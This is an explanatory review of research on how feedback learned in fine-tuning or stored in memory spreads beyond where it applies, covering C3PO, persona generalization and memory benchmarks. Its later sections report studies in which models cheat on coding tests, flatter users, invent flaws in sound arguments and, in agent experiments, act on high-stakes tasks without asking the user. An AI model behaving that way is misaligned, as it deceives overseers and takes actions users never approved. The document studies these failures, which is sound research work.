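Fine-tuning on a few corrected emails can't stop a model from applying the feedback too widely, because the emails all come from situations where the feedback applies. The rules "be brief to the boss", "be brief in emails" and "be brief" fit ten shortened emails to the boss equally well, and would fit a thousand equally well. The loss includes no term for any other prompt, yet answers to other prompts change because they depend on the same parameters. To learn where the feedback stops applying, the model also needs examples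 in which its behaviour should stay the same.

### How C3PO marks the boundary

Stephan and colleagues set out this problem in 2024, using 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. They wrote half of these themselves and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), builds a training set from each piece:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback could matter.
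2. In each category, it writes in-scope prompts and near-scope prompts. For the brief emails, asking the boss for a day off would be in scope, and writing to a colleague would be near scope.
3. The researchers add out-of-scope prompts from a public collection of mixed instructions.
4. The model answers every prompt as usual, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

A person therefore writes at most one sentence for each lesson. Models write the in-scope and near-scope prompts and all the answers. The training loss has three parts:

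$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, with each revision preferred to the original answer. The other two are supervised fine-tuning losses on 960 out-of-scope and 960 near-scope prompts. Their targets are the model's own original answers, which discourages changes on those prompts. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of these two losses.

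Stephan and colleagues also work out what the first term aims for. Let $\pi^-$ be the original model and $\pi^+$ the same model when it revises its answer using the feedback. The best policy for this term is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^+(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}\; \pi^-(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the revising model. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is proportional to $(\pi^+)^2/\pi^-$. If the revising model is equally likely to write either of two emails, but the original model was five times as likely to write the first, the second email gets five times the weight of the first. Preference training can therefore push the model away from its old habits more strongly than imitation would. The formula describes only in-scope prompts, so it does not rule out unwanted changes on other prompts.

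### What C3PO gained and gave up

The researchers scored each answer against the original model's answer to the same prompt. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as limits on length, a simple rule gave 1 if only the new answer followed the feedback, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 scored the rest on a scale from −1 to 1. $S_{\text{in}}$ is the average score on in-scope prompts. $S_{\text{out}}$ is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, because a change in either direction is unwanted there. The overall score is $(S_{\text{in}} + 1 - S_{\text{out}})/2$.

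The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Context distillation fine-tunes the model on the revised answers and leaves the feedback out of the prompt, much as ILF does.

| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
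| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, with examples of unchanged behaviour | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Adherence to the feedback was about a sixth lower with C3PO than with prompting, and unwanted change to other answers was 70% lower. On these figures, prompting would be better only for a user who values following the feedback more than about three times as much as leaving other answers alone. Context distillation with examples of unchanged behaviour protected other answers slightly better than C3PO, but adherence was much lower.

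Preference training without the two preserving terms spread the feedback to other prompts, as expected, but it scored surprisingly low even on prompts where the feedback applied. The preserving terms may also keep the model's answers from deteriorating in general.

The researchers also tried a stricter constraint that made the model match the original model's full probability distribution at every token of the out-of-scope answers, but the model then followed the feedback substantially less. To combine lessons, they trained separate parameter adjustments for two pieces of feedback and added them together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as it had followed each alone.

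GPT-4 decided where each piece of feedback applied and also did most of the scoring, so a mistake about where feedback applies could affect both. The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, so it is unclear whether the model would apply feedback correctly to kinds of request that GPT-4 didn't think of. Part of the remaining 0.150 may be noise, since even an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same prompt.

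### How far trained behaviour spreads in newer models

The problem has since appeared in ChatGPT, which used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". One training reward encouraged that personality's playful style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

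Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes mentions about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The habit was concentrated where the reward had applied, but a third of the mentions came from responses outside Nerdy. Some of these outputs then entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress goblin mentions.

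*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 120 fine-tuned models. Each model learned one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Behaviour tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model in a state further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models.

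Their remedy resembles C3PO's preserving terms. While the model learns the behaviour under one prompt, a penalty keeps its answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model $f_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x) \,\big\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model under training and $s_{\text{default}}$ is the default prompt. A simpler version mixes the original model's answers into the training data. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B displayed each behaviour after training under the "helpful assistant" prompt.

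| Behaviour | Constraint | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| | Original answers | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Cheating on coding tests | None | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| | KL penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| | Original answers | 85.1% | 9.2% |

This improves on C3PO in that the constraint also protected prompts the model hadn't seen in training, even though it was applied only to the default prompt. Matching full distributions weakened the lesson for Stephan and colleagues, but it didn't here. That may be because a system prompt shows clearly where the feedback applies, while an email to the boss differs from one to a colleague in the content of the request.

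In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty cut cheating under the training prompt from 49.8% to 0.2%, with little loss of accuracy. The penalty removed the behaviour instead of confining it. That is desirable when the behaviour is cheating, but if a reviewer had asked for the behaviour, the feedback would have been lost.

Ordinary training settings offer much less control. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers in one subject, then measured the same trait in others. The two rates roughly followed

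$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates inside and outside the training subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large parameters mostly moved a model along this line, so it spread the trait less only by learning it less.

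Training only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope $b$ for unsafe advice. From medical questions to home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when training only the first three layers. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject. The results suggest that some learned behaviors are much harder to confine to the training subject than others, although these models learned from answers written to display a trait, not from critiques.

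### Current assistants with feedback in memory

Many assistants now store feedback as notes and add them to later prompts. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but the assistant still has to decide where each note applies. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes and emojis. GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences in 41% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 86%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut GPT-5.2's rate to 22% and Gemini's to 13%, while Gemini's use of suitable preferences fell only from 89% to 85%.

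Newer models still fail a harder test, *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Each pair gives the same request and the same user preference in two situations, and the preference should affect the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the preference should not affect the answer because the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn, but Claude Opus 5 told them to skip the urn and get coffee somewhere else later. Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, written answers used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%. A stricter instruction raised Astra's success from 18% to 27%.

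Most of the models did much better when they could choose from prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66% of pairs when choosing, compared with 9% when writing its own answers. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found a similar gap in smaller open models. When asked only whether each preference suited a BenchPreS message, Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences. When it wrote the messages, the same preferences scored 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they showed. Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer next made it choose to apply preferences more often, although it could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable ones about as well. Subtracting a fixed amount from its score for "apply" reduced its misuse of preferences.

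The consequences are more serious for agents. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents later faced simulated high-stakes tasks that called for checking with the user first. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking on everyday tasks outside coding.

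| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The researchers designed these tasks to bring out harm, so the rates don't show how often it happens in practice. The stronger models did better on some tasks but not others. With notes from users' complaints that feedback had missed their errors, Fable 5 claimed flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

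Since 2024, models have become good at recognising where feedback applies when asked only that, but they often fail to act accordingly when doing a task. None of these newer studies repeats the C3PO experiment by training a current model on human critiques and testing it on near-scope prompts.

### Whether naming a criterion narrows the lesson

Naming a criterion could make a model either less or more likely to apply feedback where it does not belong. "Emails to the boss are under 100 words" specifies where it applies, while "Brevity" could apply to any text. The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments trained models on the same corrections with and without a named criterion.

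The most encouraging result comes from *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 29 checks based on one user's stored corrections. The agents complied 54.0% of the time when they saw the relevant rules as plain text, and 70.1% when each rule came with a stated scope and explicit criteria for checking it. But the system also used those criteria to check the agents' work, which may explain much of the gain. The test covered only cases where the rules applied, so it shows that explicit criteria help agents follow feedback, but not whether they stop agents from applying it where it does not belong.

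Narrowing the scope of the agents' notes did little to prevent unsafe actions in Liang and colleagues' experiments. A judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, but the narrower notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. For some models, the full transcript, which kept the original circumstances, led to less harm than the note, so turning the experience into a rule seems to have made matters worse.

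Naming a behaviour during training has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model associates it with that request. Cheating under the default prompt fell from 41.8% to 23.3%, but results varied widely between runs, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

A criterion's name alone therefore seems unlikely to set the scope of a lesson. Examples of where the lesson does and does not apply have worked better, and people could supply them. For *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two office workers marked which of their own corrections to an assistant expressed a lasting standard, then judged whether each should affect another task.

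Records sorted by criterion might provide such examples with little extra work, although this is conjecture. If the airline agent refunds the full price of a refundable ticket and a reviewer marks "Refunded the right amount" as met, that approval is a near-scope example. Together with the correction on the economy ticket, it shows that the €100 fee depends on the fare. A reviewer who comments only on mistakes would not record that approval.
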